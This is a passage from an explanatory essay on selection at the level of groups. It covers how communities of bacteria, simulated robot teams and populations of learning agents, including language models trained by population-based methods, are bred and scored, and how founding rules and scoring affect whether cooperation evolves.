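"Better heredity" here means that communities reliably pass on the mixture at which their cells settle. If the cells of one lineage settle at 60% red and those of another at 50%, their descendants will too, and selection can favour one lineage over the other. Correction makes accidental differences less heritable by the breeders' measure, realized heritability, because a community that is 60% red by chance has offspring that return to 50%.

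Small founding samples and short cycles help the breeder in the model of Lee and colleagues, where cells always have room to grow. In the model of Doulcier and colleagues, samples that are too small or cycles that are too short prevent correction from evolving, because communities are scored before crowding has had any effect. A breeder therefore needs variation and frequent ranking when communities can't regulate their own mixture, but has to give them time to interact if the aim is for them to evolve that ability.

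Nobody has yet shown that the yellow bacteria evolved a correction of this kind, though Rainey predicts it. The 35 cycles showed only that ranking can maintain a mixture, and stochastic correction is enough to explain that.

### When the ranking stops

Doulcier and colleagues also tested what happened to purple communities when the program stopped ranking them and discarded communities at random. They started with the colours the population had reached after 10,000 cycles. With the cells' original traits, every community had a single colour in fewer than ten cycles. With the evolved traits and no further mutation, most communities stayed close to half and half. With mutation, the mixture held for more than 200 cycles, but the correction eventually decayed because communities whose cells had lost it were no longer at a disadvantage.

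This test stopped only the ranking. The program still kept communities apart, founded each one from a single parent and gave it room to grow. The communities had therefore endogenized one part of their heredity, since they restored their mixture themselves, but they still depended on the program for their boundaries and reproduction.

Doulcier, Takacs and colleagues (2024), in *Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, distinguish three degrees of stability. An ecologically unstable trait disappears within a few generations as existing variants replace it. An evolutionarily unstable trait lasts longer but gives way to a succession of new mutants. They place the purple communities' mixture in this second class. An evolutionarily stable trait resists any mutant that differs from it only slightly.

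They explain how a trait could become stable in this last sense through hysteresis, in which a system that has moved from one stable state to another stays there after the original conditions return. In their model, cells live in patches with a limited resource and either divide or leave for an empty patch. A heritable trait, θ, is the probability that a cell divides when it is alone, and also the probability that it leaves when other cells are present. Cells with θ = 0.5 behave the same whether or not they are alone. With θ = 1, a cell always divides when alone and always leaves when other cells are present, so a patch sends out as many founders as its resource allows.

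In patches with 100 units of resource, θ has two stable values, about 0.41 and 1. Values in between do worse, and about 0.66 does worst, so a population at 0.41 can't reach 1 by small steps. In patches with 20 units, only θ = 1 is stable. The modellers moved populations from the 100-unit patches to the 20-unit ones and later back. Populations that had passed 0.66 before they returned went on to θ = 1 and stayed there, while those that returned too early could slide back to 0.41.

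In this model, a trait can outlast the conditions that produced it only if, under ordinary conditions, a barrier of less successful values separates the old state from the new one. The special conditions must remove that barrier and last until the population is past it. In a simpler version, where cells couldn't sense their neighbours, each patch size had only one stable value, and the population followed every change in patch size. The result is a limited guide to larger groups, because the coordinated groups contained only one or two cells at a time, and the hysteresis tended to disappear when the modellers allowed bigger ones. The patches also remained throughout.

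Bourrat (2022), in *Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality by Endogenization of Scaffolded Properties*, removed more of the outside structure. In his simulation, slow-growing cells are also sticky, so they tend to stay on their patch and keep others out. At fixed intervals, if a patch has cells that grow slowly enough, one of them can leave to found a new group. The scaffold blocks all other movement between patches. The growth rate usually fell below 0.3 with the scaffold but rose to nearly its maximum of 2 without it.

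Bourrat then removed the scaffold after 1,500 of 30,000 cell generations. The growth rate stayed below 0.5 where the intervals between foundings were short and patches could hold only a few cells before they collapsed. There, a slightly faster mutant tended to exhaust its patch before it could benefit from moving on its own. With long intervals or large patches, reproducing alone was more advantageous, and fast growth returned. Even the groups that lasted resisted only small mutations, and a cell that jumped straight to fast growth could have invaded them easily. The timing of foundings was also still imposed from outside, and Bourrat calls the results preliminary.

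He draws a distinction that fits the coloured bacteria well. Groups that meet Lewontin's conditions only because of a scaffold have "Darwinian-like" properties, while those that meet them through mechanisms of their own have Darwinian ones. The yellow communities are Darwinian-like. An equal mixture is useful to them only because somebody ranks them by colour, so once the ranking stops, a mutant that upsets the mixture pays no price. A trait is much more likely to last if losing it also costs the group something under ordinary conditions. (A stored team configuration can keep any trait for as long as nobody edits it, but that is the stability of an unchanged file and doesn't show that the trait would resist changes.)

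### Breeding communities for useful work

Biologists have tried to breed communities of many species for purposes such as breaking down pollutants or helping plants grow. In *The effectiveness of artificial microbial community selection*, Yu, Zhang and Zhang (2023) analysed 13 experiments that compared selected communities with controls whose parents were chosen at random. Selection had a positive effect in eight of them, but the average effect was not significantly different from zero. In one experiment, the selected line did about nine times as well as its control. Without that experiment, the average improvement was about 9%, just short of statistical significance. Selection worked better when breeders had more communities to choose from and didn't mix the chosen ones before founding new ones. Thirteen experiments are too few for firm conclusions, but the harm from mixing agrees with what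 happened when researchers pooled cells from different bacterial mats.

In *Understanding microbial community dynamics to improve optimal microbiome selection*, Wright, Gibson and Christie-Oleza (2019) traced a failure of selection to timing. They bred marine communities to break down chitin, the material of shrimp shells. Every nine days they measured the activity of chitin-degrading enzymes in 30 communities, pooled the best three and founded 30 new ones from the mixture. In nine of the first 14 rounds, the selected line did worse than a line with randomly chosen parents.

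Daily measurements showed that activity now peaked on day 4 and had collapsed by day 9. By the time of scoring, bacteria that live on what others produce had replaced many of the chitin degraders, and single-celled predators had also multiplied. When the researchers shortened the cycle to four days, activity rose at first, but the peak then moved to day 2. In a second experiment, they measured activity every day and founded new communities just after the peak. Activity reached almost 90 micromoles per litre per day within seven rounds, compared with a maximum of 0.9 in the first experiment. They had also changed the temperature, containers and shaking, but activity in the randomly chosen line stayed at about its earlier level, so those changes probably don't explain the increase. Successful selection can therefore make a fixed reset interval too long, because better communities finish the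 job sooner and decay sooner.

Arias-Sánchez, Vessman and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial selection improves pollutant degradation by bacterial communities*, succeeded by taking communities apart between rounds. They started with 29 combinations of four species from a pool of 11 and grew them for four days on an industrial metalworking fluid. They then separated the species of the ten best communities and built 29 new communities from them, each with four species in equal amounts. In 21 of these, they swapped one species for another. They also lowered a community's score if one of its species had died out. After 18 rounds, the five best communities broke down 73% of the pollutant on average, compared with 62% at the start and 63% in a line with randomly chosen parents.

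Rebuilding the communities with equal amounts of each species removed most of the sampling error that affects the yellow bacteria, and swapping species maintained variation. But most of the species had hardly changed, and the experimenters had tried 167 of the 174 possible combinations. They also found a pair of species that did at least as well as the best community of four. The gain came mainly from finding a good combination of species, so the new communities inherited something closer to a team's configuration than to a sample of the parent community's cells.

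A selected line can also beat its control without improving. *Artificially selecting bacterial communities using propagule strategies* (Chang, Osborne and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments in which the selected communities ended ahead of their controls. In one, the selected line had not improved, but the control had declined. In the other, the selected line improved only until descendants of the best original community had replaced all the rest, leaving no variation.

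## Robot teams bred under four rules

Breeders of bacterial communities score the whole community because they can't easily score each cell. An operator of robots or software agents can score either the team or each member, and can decide separately how to found the next teams. A small calculation shows how much each decision matters.

Suppose there are many teams of four agents, with equal numbers of teams that have four helpers, three, one and none. Half of all agents are then helpers. In a team with *h* helpers, each agent scores 5 + 2*h*, less 3 if it is a helper itself, so the team totals are 40, 35, 25 and 20. Helping raises the team's total, but a helper scores less than any teammate that doesn't help. In a team with three helpers, each helper scores 8 and the fourth agent scores 11. The number of exact copies left is proportional to score.

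One rule is to copy whole teams according to their totals. Teams of four helpers then make up a third of the next generation and teams without helpers a sixth. The share of helpers rises from 0.500 to 0.604 after one cycle and to 0.695 after two.

Another option is to copy agents according to their own scores and assign the copies to new teams at random. The share of helpers first rises to 0.567, because seven in eight helpers started in teams where most members helped. But once the agents are mixed, helpers no longer have better teammates than anyone else, and they score 1 point less than non-helpers on average. Their share falls to 0.535 in the second cycle and keeps falling.

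The operator could also copy agents according to their own scores but fill each new team with four clones of a single agent. The share of helpers after the first cycle is again 0.567, because the same agents succeed. But every team now consists entirely of helpers, who score 10 each, or entirely of non-helpers, who score 5 each. The share of helpers rises to 0.723 after the second cycle and keeps rising.

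Helpers die out under random mixing and take over under cloning, although the two rules use the same scores and differ only in how they found teams. After two cycles, cloning has produced slightly more helpers than whole-team copying, even though cloning ignores team totals. How the operator founds teams can therefore matter more than whether it scores teams or agents.

### The Price equation

The Price equation, which bears the name of the geneticist George Price, separates what happens between teams from what happens inside them. Let *p* be a team's share of helpers and *w* the number of copies its members leave. The share of helpers in the whole population then changes by

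Cov(*w*, *p*)/*W* + E(*w* × *d*)/*W*,

where *W* is the average of *w*, and *d* is the share of helpers among a team's copies minus *p*. The first term is positive if teams with more helpers leave more copies. The second is the average change inside teams, with more weight on teams that leave more copies.

In the first cycle of random mixing, a team with three helpers leaves 24 copies of helpers for every 11 copies of its other member, so helpers fall from 75% of the team to 69% of its copies. In a team with one helper, they fall from 25% to 16%. Their share doesn't change in teams made up of a single kind. Over the whole population, the change within teams contributes −0.037 and the difference between teams contributes +0.104, so helpers gain overall.

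In the second cycle, the between-team part shrinks to +0.039 and the within-team part becomes more negative, at −0.071. Random mixing causes both changes by making teams more alike, which cuts the variance of *p* from 0.156 to 0.061, and by raising the share of teams with both kinds of agent from half to 86%. The within-team part is always zero under whole-team copying because each copy keeps its parent's mixture. It is zero under cloning from the second cycle on because no team then has both kinds.

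Random mixing makes large teams even more alike than small ones. As with the founding samples of bacteria, the variance between teams falls in inverse proportion to team size, so teams of 64 have one-sixteenth the variance of teams of four. This may partly explain why, in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), selection among groups partly restored cooperation in groups of four in two of three games, but not in groups of 64.

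The equation is only bookkeeping, however. The between-team part can be positive even if each agent's score is independent of its teammates.

### Ten robots and three foraging tasks

In *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009) tested the same choices on simulated robots. Ten small two-wheeled robots searched an arena 50 cm square for tokens and pushed them to a white wall. A simple neural network steered each robot, and the robot's 256-bit genome encoded the network's 32 connection strengths. All ten robots in a clone team shared one genome, while each robot in a mixed team had its own.

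Crossing the two kinds of team with two kinds of selection gives four breeding rules. Under all of them, the chance of becoming a parent was proportional to score. The program usually copied a single parent's genome, combined two parents' genomes 5% of the time, and flipped each bit with a probability of 5%, or about 13 bits per genome. The rules differed in how they chose parents and filled teams:

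- Clone teams, individual selection: the program picked two robots from the whole population by their own scores, made one new genome from them and gave it to all ten members of a new team.
- Clone teams, team selection: it picked two teams by their total scores, made one new genome from theirs and gave it to all ten members.
- Mixed teams, individual selection: for each of the ten places in a new team, it picked two robots by their own scores and made a new genome.
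- Mixed teams, team selection: for each of the ten places, it picked two teams by their total scores, took a random member from each and made a new genome from those two.

The robots had three tasks. In the first, the arena held six small tokens that one robot could push alone, and each token gave 1 point to the robot that delivered it. In the second, the arena held four large tokens that took at least two robots to push. Delivering one gave each of the ten team members 1 point, whether or not they had helped, so cooperating put no robot at a disadvantage.

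The third task had both kinds of token, and cooperating now put a robot at a disadvantage within its team. A large token earned the team 10 points and a small one only 1. But idle teammates gained as much from a large token as the robots that pushed it, while the point for a small token went only to the robot that delivered it.

For each combination of rule and task, Waibel and colleagues ran 20 separate populations of 100 teams for 300 generations. Each team's score was its average over ten three-minute trials. They then tested the best team from each run another 1,000 times. The table compares the rules within each task. For the third task, it also shows which kind of token teams collected a larger proportion of.

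| Breeding rule | Small tokens only | Large tokens only | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone teams, individual selection | Middle | Highest | Highest; large tokens |
| Clone teams, team selection | Middle | Highest | Highest; large tokens |
| Mixed teams, individual selection | Highest | Lower | Lower; small tokens |
| Mixed teams, team selection | Lowest | Lower | Lower; large tokens |

When there were only small tokens, mixed teams under individual selection came close to the maximum score. They had an advantage unrelated to teamwork, because a population of mixed teams tried 1,000 genomes per generation, while a population of clone teams tried 100. When Waibel and colleagues gave both the same number of genomes and the same number of trials per genome, mixed teams under individual selection did no better than clones. Mixed teams under team selection still did worst.

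With only large tokens, the best clone teams scored up to 70% higher than the best mixed teams. Equalising the number of genomes didn't close the gap. Shared points could also have hidden which robots performed well, so Waibel and colleagues ran a version that gave 5 points to each of the two robots that moved a token. Mixed teams under individual selection then beat mixed teams under team selection but still scored below the clones. A likely reason is that a robot in a mixed team has to work with nine different partners that change every generation, while a clone works only with copies of itself.

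With both kinds of token, the two sorts of mixed team had similar total scores (*P* = 0.49) but behaved differently. Robots selected for their own scores concentrated on small tokens, as one would expect from the second option in the opening calculation. Robots selected by their team's score collected a higher proportion of the large ones. A recent review, *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, summarises the finding as unrelated robots evolving towards small tokens, but this happened only under individual selection. (Language models in a shared-risk game give a similar picture: in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), choosing models by their payoff relative to the others at the table favoured the one that contributed least.)

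In a further experiment, Waibel and colleagues bred mixed teams under individual selection on the third task for 300 generations, but gave the points for each large token to the two robots that moved it. Cooperation evolved, and teams collected a higher proportion of large tokens than of small ones. The experimenters then went back to sharing the points among all ten robots. By generation 500, the preference had reversed and team scores had dropped significantly. Some robots still pushed large tokens, apparently because robots with such simple networks couldn't reliably distinguish them from small ones. Individual selection can therefore sustain cooperation between unrelated agents if the score rewards the agents that do the work, but in many tasks those agents can't be identified.

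Scoring individual robots rather than whole teams made no significant difference for clone teams in any task. This is expected when parents are picked in proportion to their scores, because a team's chance of being picked then equals the combined chances of its ten members, who all have the same genome. If only the top scorers reproduced, individual selection could favour genomes that produce one outstanding robot and nine poor ones. But when Waibel and colleagues bred from the best 30%, they again found no difference between the two clone rules.

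The researchers recommend mixed teams under individual selection for tasks that need no cooperation and clone teams for tasks that do. They also call clone teams a safe choice when it is hard to judge in advance how much cooperation a task needs, as long as the task doesn't reward specialised roles. Because clone teams try fewer genomes and may settle too early on a poor solution, the researchers suggest using many teams. They advise against mixed teams under team selection for cooperative tasks without specialised roles.

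### What the four rules breed

This last piece of advice doesn't show that selecting whole teams is a poor way to breed teams of different agents. The 2009 experiment didn't test that, because none of its four rules copies a mixed team intact, as the first option in the opening calculation does.

Under the rule for mixed teams and team selection, the program chose parent teams separately for each of the ten places in a new team. If all 100 teams had the same chance of being chosen, the members of a new team would typically come from nine or ten different teams. A successful team had more descendants in the next generation, but they were scattered across the new teams, so no new team was likely to resemble it more than the others did. This is multilevel selection 1, in which a team adds members to a pool but has no offspring teams of its own.

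The team's score is then an imprecise measure of each member. Suppose that each robot's contribution is passed on perfectly and doesn't depend on its teammates, as is roughly true with small tokens. If robots reproduce in proportion to score, choosing parents by the total score of a ten-robot team improves the average robot only a tenth as fast as choosing them by their own scores. Team scoring puts good robots in bad teams at a disadvantage and helps bad robots in good teams. Waibel and colleagues give essentially this explanation for the rule's poor results with small tokens.

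The same rule, applied to the four kinds of team in the opening calculation, gives a share of helpers of 0.604 after one cycle and 0.641 after two. Because agents gain no advantage by outscoring their teammates, helpers continue to spread, which they do not do when the operator scores individual agents and mixes them. But they spread more slowly than under whole-team copying, where their share reaches 0.695, because mixing has made the teams more alike. The robot results fit this pattern, as selection by team score preserved a preference for large tokens but produced inefficient teams.

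The names of the rules are therefore misleading about what is being bred. "Team selection" of mixed teams breeds individual robots using their teams' scores. "Individual selection" of clone teams breeds teams as well as robots, because all ten members share a genome and choosing one robot amounts to choosing its team. Each new clone team has one parent team, or occasionally two, and differs from them only through mutation and recombination. A single founder has the same effect here as a single founding cell in the bacterial mats.

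In *Methods for Artificial Evolution of Truly Cooperative Robots*, a short account of this research, Floreano and Keller describe team-level selection as reproducing the entire team. That is true of the clone teams, but the experiment never reproduced a mixed team whole. The difference matters for AI agents because their operators can copy a mixed team's entire configuration.

### Teams of partial relatives

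The 2009 experiment compared only teams of clones and teams whose members were no more alike than any two robots in the population. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) tested intermediate levels of relatedness in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*. Under Hamilton's rule, helping should spread when relatedness, *r*, exceeds the ratio of cost to benefit.

The opening calculation follows this rule. A helper loses 3 points but gets 2 back from its own help, for a net loss of 1. Its three teammates gain 2 points each, or 6 in total. Helpers should therefore spread when *r* is above 1/6. In the starting population, *r* is 0.5. Random mixing reduces it to 0, and cloning raises it to 1.

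In the 2011 experiment, groups of eight simulated robots pushed food items to a wall, and each robot's network also determined whether the robot kept the reward for an item or shared it among the other seven. The experimenters set relatedness (*r*) by choosing how many members of a group were clones. A group of seven clones and one other robot had an *r* of about 0.75, and a group made up of three sets of clones, with three, three and two robots, had an *r* of about 0.25. The experimenters combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit and ran 20 populations of 200 groups for each combination.

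After 500 generations, sharing was common when *r* was higher than the ratio of cost to benefit and rare when it was lower. When the two were equal, robots shared about half the items on average, as they had at the start, though chance made the populations differ widely. The program always selected robots by their own rewards, so at any given cost and benefit, whether sharing spread depended only on how the groups were founded.

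Hamilton's rule predicted the outcome even though mutations often had large effects and interacted with one another, contrary to assumptions of his original theory. But the experimenters had set up the task so that the costs and benefits of sharing were additive. In most cooperative work, the value of one agent's help depends on what the others do, so no single ratio of cost to benefit describes it.

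Other behaviours show a similar pattern. Floreano and Keller describe robots that could light up near food or poison, two things that looked the same from a distance. Related robots and robots selected by team score evolved signals that helped others find the food, but unrelated robots selected individually did not. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, robots always paired with their own clones evolved high rates of helping, while those paired with random partners evolved very low rates in all ten simulations.

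### Teams with specialised roles

Waibel and colleagues left out tasks that reward specialised roles. People most often build mixed teams of AI agents for such tasks, for example when a team needs both programmers and testers. Later experiments show that filling a team with clones need not rule out the best design for these tasks, and that copying a mixed team whole causes other problems.

Ferrante, Turgut and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of Self-Organized Task Specialization in Robot Swarms*, evolved teams of four cloned robots by selecting whole teams, a choice they based on earlier comparative work. The robots fetched items from the top of a slope, a task modelled on leafcutter ants. A robot could carry an item all the way to the nest, or one robot could drop items down the slope and another collect them at the bottom, so that neither had to climb up and down. A team's score was the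 number of items that reached the nest, with no reward for dividing the work.

In 13 of 22 runs, teams evolved to retrieve most items by dividing the work. The best evolved team brought in 135 items on average, not significantly fewer than the 144 of a hand-programmed team with two permanent droppers and two permanent collectors. The evolved robots had no permanent roles. In one team, all four robots first climbed to the source, and some moved down to collect as items piled up below. Identical robots can therefore specialise if they respond to different situations, much as cells with the same genes become skin or muscle. The division of labour depended on the slope and never evolved on flat ground.

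van Diggelen, De Carlo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of specialized Collective Behaviors in Evolving Heterogeneous Swarms*, built two roles into one genome. Each swarm had 20 robots, and half the genome controlled ten of them while the other half controlled the other ten. The swarm's task was to find the brightest spot in an arena, although no robot could sense by itself which way the light increased. The score was the average brightness at the robots' positions.

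The two halves evolved different behaviours without being rewarded for differing. One kind of robot moved in a more coordinated way and was better at finding the light from a distance, while the other was better at staying close to it. When van Diggelen and colleagues retested the best swarm from its usual starting distance, an even mixture scored 0.43, compared with 0.33 and 0.38 for swarms of only one kind. When the robots started at the centre, a swarm of only the second kind did at least as well as any mixture.

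Here selection could act on the combination of roles, because each genome contained both and received a single score. Descent is less clear, because a new swarm had no particular parent. The search method drew new genomes from a probability distribution, which it kept adjusting towards successful ones. But it also tracked which values tended to succeed together across the two halves of the genome, so it could preserve combinations that random mixing would break up.

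A team's proportions become harder to preserve as it gains more roles. *Evolving Team Compositions by Agent Swapping* (Lichocki, Wischmann and colleagues, 2013) studied populations in which each genome listed a whole team, so selection copied whole teams, and members were then swapped between them. A simplified test had 1,000 teams of 1,000 agents, with 10,000 possible types of agent. The agents did nothing, and a team was scored only on how closely its make-up matched a target. The target contained 10, 100 or 1,000 types of agent in equal numbers.

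Lichocki and colleagues compared two ways of swapping agents between teams. When agents could move only to the same place in another team, the population became uniform too early, and some places permanently lost types that the target needed. When they could move to any place, the needed types spread, but swapping kept disrupting their proportions. For example, swapping can turn two teams of one programmer and one tester into a team of two programmers and a team of two testers. With free swapping, scores were 35% lower for a target of 1,000 types than for a target of ten.

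Using free swapping for 500 generations and then same-place swapping for another 500 worked better than using either alone. The first phase found the right agents and the second arranged them into teams. Lichocki and colleagues also point out that assigning agents to teams at random, as Waibel and colleagues did with their mixed teams, has the same weakness as free swapping when a task needs highly specialised agents. An operator who combines agents from two successful configurations should therefore keep testers in tester roles, at least once the search has found good testers.

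Researchers still disagree about the best way to breed teams with roles. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite earlier experiments with five robots in which teams with mixed founders did better than teams of clones. But *On the Evolution of Homogeneous Multi-Robot Teams* (2014) concludes that details of the task, including how it is scored, influence evolution more than how related the team members are. *Evolving behavior allocations in robot swarms* (2023) reports better results from first evolving a range of behaviours and then allocating them to robots than from evolving mixed swarms directly.

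Specialists that evolve separately can work poorly together. In *On the Cost of Evolving Task Specialization in Multi-Robot Systems*, Leopardi, Hamann and colleagues (2026) returned to the leafcutter task. They evolved droppers, collectors and generalists in single-robot trials, then tested them in pairs. Pairs of generalists retrieved more items than any dropper-collector pair. The weaker member limits how well a specialist pair can do, and robots that strayed into their partner's area met situations they had not evolved to handle.

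The comparison used only three evolutionary runs for each behaviour. Specialists also had one-minute trials, while generalists had four-minute trials, so a dropper and a collector together received half as much simulated time as a generalist. More training might narrow the gap. But training time does not easily explain the results for the two best collectors. They scored equally when tested alone, but when each worked with the best dropper, one pair did best of all the specialist pairs and the other did worst. One collector covered the whole area where items landed, while the other circled on one side of it.

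## Training agents that share an evolved motive

The robots in the foraging experiments kept the connection strengths set by their genomes for life, but many AI agents learn while they act. Anyone who breeds such agents can copy both what an agent has learned and the settings that control how it learns. These settings, called hyperparameters, include the learning rate, which determines how much each new result changes the agent. Bad settings can waste weeks of training, and settings that suit the start of training often don't suit the end.

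Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, proposed finding good settings by a kind of breeding. Their method, developed at DeepMind, starts many neural networks with random settings, usually a few dozen, and trains them in parallel. In a version that worked well, each network repeats the following steps:

1. It trains for a while with its own settings.
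2. The program measures its performance and compares it with the rest of the population.
3. If the network is in the bottom fifth, the program picks a random network from the top fifth and copies that network's settings and weights (the numbers that hold what it has learned) over the weaker one's.
4. The program multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2.
5. Training continues from the copied weights.

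This is resetting and respawning applied to single networks instead of teams. A copy of what the strong network learned replaces what the weak one learned, and both networks continue from there. Biologists would call this inheritance Lamarckian, because offspring receive what their parent acquired during its life. The bug-fixing operator creates the same kind of inheritance by saving a team's memory files as they stand in the evening.

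On 15 tasks in a three-dimensional game world, networks trained with the method averaged 106% of human level, compared with 93% for the same number of networks trained separately. Copying only the weights or only the settings helped less than copying both. Jaderberg and colleagues also drew family trees for two of their populations, and in each, every final network descended from a single initial one. Repeated copying is expected to reduce variation in this way, although continued learning and altered settings keep the copies from being identical. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026), a version that copies weights but never alters the settings had the least varied behaviour of three population methods on six of eleven tasks.

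Engineers now use the method on language models. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, trained eight copies of a small model on logic puzzles. Test scores for such models are noisy, so the program overwrote a copy only if it was far behind the best, and altered its settings if it was moderately behind. It also compared copies after equal running time, so that none could score higher just because it had trained longer.

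With carefully tuned initial settings, the eight learners averaged 77.6% on the test, against 75.4% for eight that trained independently. With poor initial settings, the figures were 76.4% and 40.9%. Copying without altering the settings reached 70.1% from the same poor start, so selection accounted for most of the improvement. On a different set of tasks, Xu and colleagues trained new learners from the beginning with the population's final settings. These did better than learners with the original settings but worse than the population itself, which suggests that the inherited weights mattered too. Designers can, however, choose what a copy inherits. In *ADEPT* (2026), which trained a robot hand in simulation, an overwritten learner received a better one's weights but kept its own place in a series of increasingly difficult exercises.

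### Capture the Flag

All these programs score and copy one learner at a time. The usual method does so even when the learners play in teams, as DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents did. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents on a video game in which two teams have five minutes to steal each other's flag. For each training match, the program drew four agents from the population, favouring those of similar skill, and put two on each side.

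Agents that received only a win or loss after five minutes learned nothing, because that was too little feedback. Each agent therefore had its own table of internal rewards for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. The agent learned from these rewards, while population-based training altered them and evaluated the changes by whether the agent's team won. Early in training, the reward for picking up the opponents' flag was large. It later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for losing a flag doubled.

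This may sound like selection of teams, since only the team's victory counted. But the program used the victories to rate individual agents. It assumed that a team's rating was the sum of its members' ratings, as if two chess players' strengths could simply be added, and looked for the individual ratings that best fitted the results. To decide whether one agent should replace another, it estimated the chance that two copies of the first would beat two copies of the second. If the agents' ratings are *a* and *b*, that chance is

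1/(1 + 10^(−2(*a* − *b*)/400)).

An agent with a 100-point lead would win 76% of such matches. The losing agent copied the winner's weights, reward table and settings, although the two teams of clones might never have played each other.

Adding up individual ratings cannot capture a collective-level trait. If two agents played badly with everyone else but very well together, the program would rate both as poor, and their partnership would end after the match anyway. In DeepMind's own account, *Capture the Flag*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) describe the agents as ones that "learn and act as individuals".

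The agents still cooperated well. A pair of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of people, and people who played in mixed teams rated the agents more collaborative than other humans. The breeding rule resembles the one Waibel and colleagues used for mixed teams under team selection, which produced inefficient robots. But the Capture the Flag program had a large advantage because it could average out the effects of good and bad partners over very many matches. Teammates also won or lost together, so an agent gained nothing by doing better than its partner.

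### Two games that selfish play ruins

In many tasks an agent can gain at its teammates' expense. Wang, Hughes and colleagues, also at DeepMind, studied two such games in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (2019). They trained a population of 50 policies (networks that each choose an agent's actions). For each 1,000-step episode, the program drew five policies to play together.

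In Cleanup, apples worth one point each grow in a field, but they grow more slowly as waste builds up in a separate body of water. The episode starts with so much waste that no apples grow, so an agent has to leave the field and clean, which earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch that the agents strip completely never recovers. In both games, an agent can fine another by tagging it. The tagger loses 1 point and the tagged agent loses 50.

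Each agent learned from its own points plus an extra term, computed by a small reward network. This term is the evolved motive. The network's inputs were five running totals, one for each player's recent earnings. At every step the program multiplied each total by 0.975 and added any new points, so a point lost half its weight after about 27 steps. If **f** stands for the five totals, the extra term was

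*v*₁ max(0, **w**₁·**f** + *b*₁) + *v*₂ max(0, **w**₂·**f** + *b*₂),

where **w**₁ and **w**₂ each contain five weights. Fourteen numbers therefore described the whole motive. With suitable values, an agent would learn as though other players' earnings were partly its own, or as though they were a loss.

The program decided what to copy based only on points from the game itself, averaged over roughly the last thousand episodes. It didn't count the extra term, so a reward network couldn't get copied just by producing large internal rewards.

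Wang and colleagues varied which players had a reward network and how the program chose partners. The table shows the five players' total return, with population-based training alone as the baseline.

| Reward network | Partners | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | 0 | 400 |
| None | Matched by cooperativeness | Same as baseline | Same as baseline |
| One per agent | Random | No better than baseline | Moderately better |
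| One per agent | Matched by cooperativeness | Very high | Very high |
| One shared by all five | Random | About as high as with matching | About as high as with matching |

A group in Harvest gets a return of 400 if everyone picks apples as fast as possible. Each tag lowers the group's return by 51 points, so eight tags are enough to cancel out 400 apples.

Individual reward networks failed with random partners for the same reason that helpers died out under random mixing. An agent whose network led it to clean collected fewer apples, and most of the benefit went to partners with other networks. Because the program copied networks according to their own agents' returns, it favoured networks that made agents selfish.

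Matching changed who benefited from cooperation by grouping agents of similar rank. In Cleanup, the program ranked agents by how many steps they had spent cleaning in the last episode, so cleaners mostly played with other cleaners. In Harvest, it ranked them by how far their return had fallen below the group's average. Matching alone did not help, probably because an agent that learns only from its own points will learn to stop cleaning, no matter who its partners are. Matching also requires a reliable measure of cooperativeness, and Wang and colleagues point out that one is not normally available in games like these.

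In the shared version, the reward networks formed a separate population, and in each episode the program drew one and gave it to all five players. The program still copied policies according to their own returns, but it copied reward networks according to the group's total return. Even with random partners, these groups did as well as matched agents, and as well as agents from earlier work with a hand-designed dislike of inequality.

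In Harvest, agents without reward networks stripped the apples extremely quickly, while agents with them spread their picking over the episode. The shared network also led to very equal returns and to less tagging than individual networks did. Returns were less equal in Cleanup even when the group did well, as one might expect if some players clean while others pick. A version of the reward network that used players' predicted future earnings instead of their recent ones was less stable and generally did worse, probably because the predictions were not useful until they became accurate.

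The two games produced different motives. In Cleanup, one of the two output weights, *v*₁ and *v*₂, fell almost to zero, leaving a simple term that made other players' earnings rewarding. In Harvest, both weights were large and had opposite signs. Such a term can reward others' earnings up to a point and penalise them beyond it, which would suit a game where a player who earns too much is destroying the orchard. Wang and colleagues cautiously suggest something similar.

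### Did sharing do the work, or the group score?

In the shared version, unlike the individual one, all five players had the same reward network, and the program scored that network on the whole group's return. The experiment didn't test these two changes separately, but a small calculation gives an idea of what each would do.

Suppose cleaning costs an agent 20 apples and gives each of the five players, including the cleaner, 10 extra apples. A lone cleaner ends up 10 apples worse off, although the group gains 30. A network that leads only its own agent to clean will therefore disappear if the program copies networks according to their agents' returns.

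If all five players have that network, each loses 20 apples and gains 50. The network would succeed even if the program scored it on the return of one randomly chosen player, because the average player's return is a fifth of the group's. So when all the players share a network, scoring the group instead of one player doesn't change which networks are favoured. It likewise made no difference in Waibel and colleagues' clone teams whether the program scored robots or teams.

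The opposite combination would keep individual networks and random partners but score each network on its group's total. The lone cleaner's network adds 30 apples to that total, so it should also spread, but more slowly than a shared network, which would add 150. Capture the Flag is close to this case, because each agent has its own reward table but a score that depends on the team. Either change might have been enough to favour cooperative motives in Cleanup and Harvest, although only an experiment could show whether selection would be strong enough.

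Selection on the shared reward networks was also partly indirect. A reward network affects behavior largely by training policies, and a policy keeps its training when it moves to a group with a different reward network. A network that promotes cooperation therefore also benefits competing networks, whose groups later receive policies it helped to train. Some of its effect stays within its own group, because each policy also received its latest internal reward as an input and could respond to it immediately. But the shared benefit should make reward networks harder to tell apart by their scores, much as pooling cells from different bacterial mats left little for selection among mats to act on. Wang and colleagues see the constant reshuffling as an advantage because it forces a reward network to work with many different policies.

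Policies still competed within each group because the program copied them according to their individual returns. In any group, the policy that left the cleaning to others had the best chance of being copied. Continued learning from the shared motive had to counteract this.

### The component or the group?

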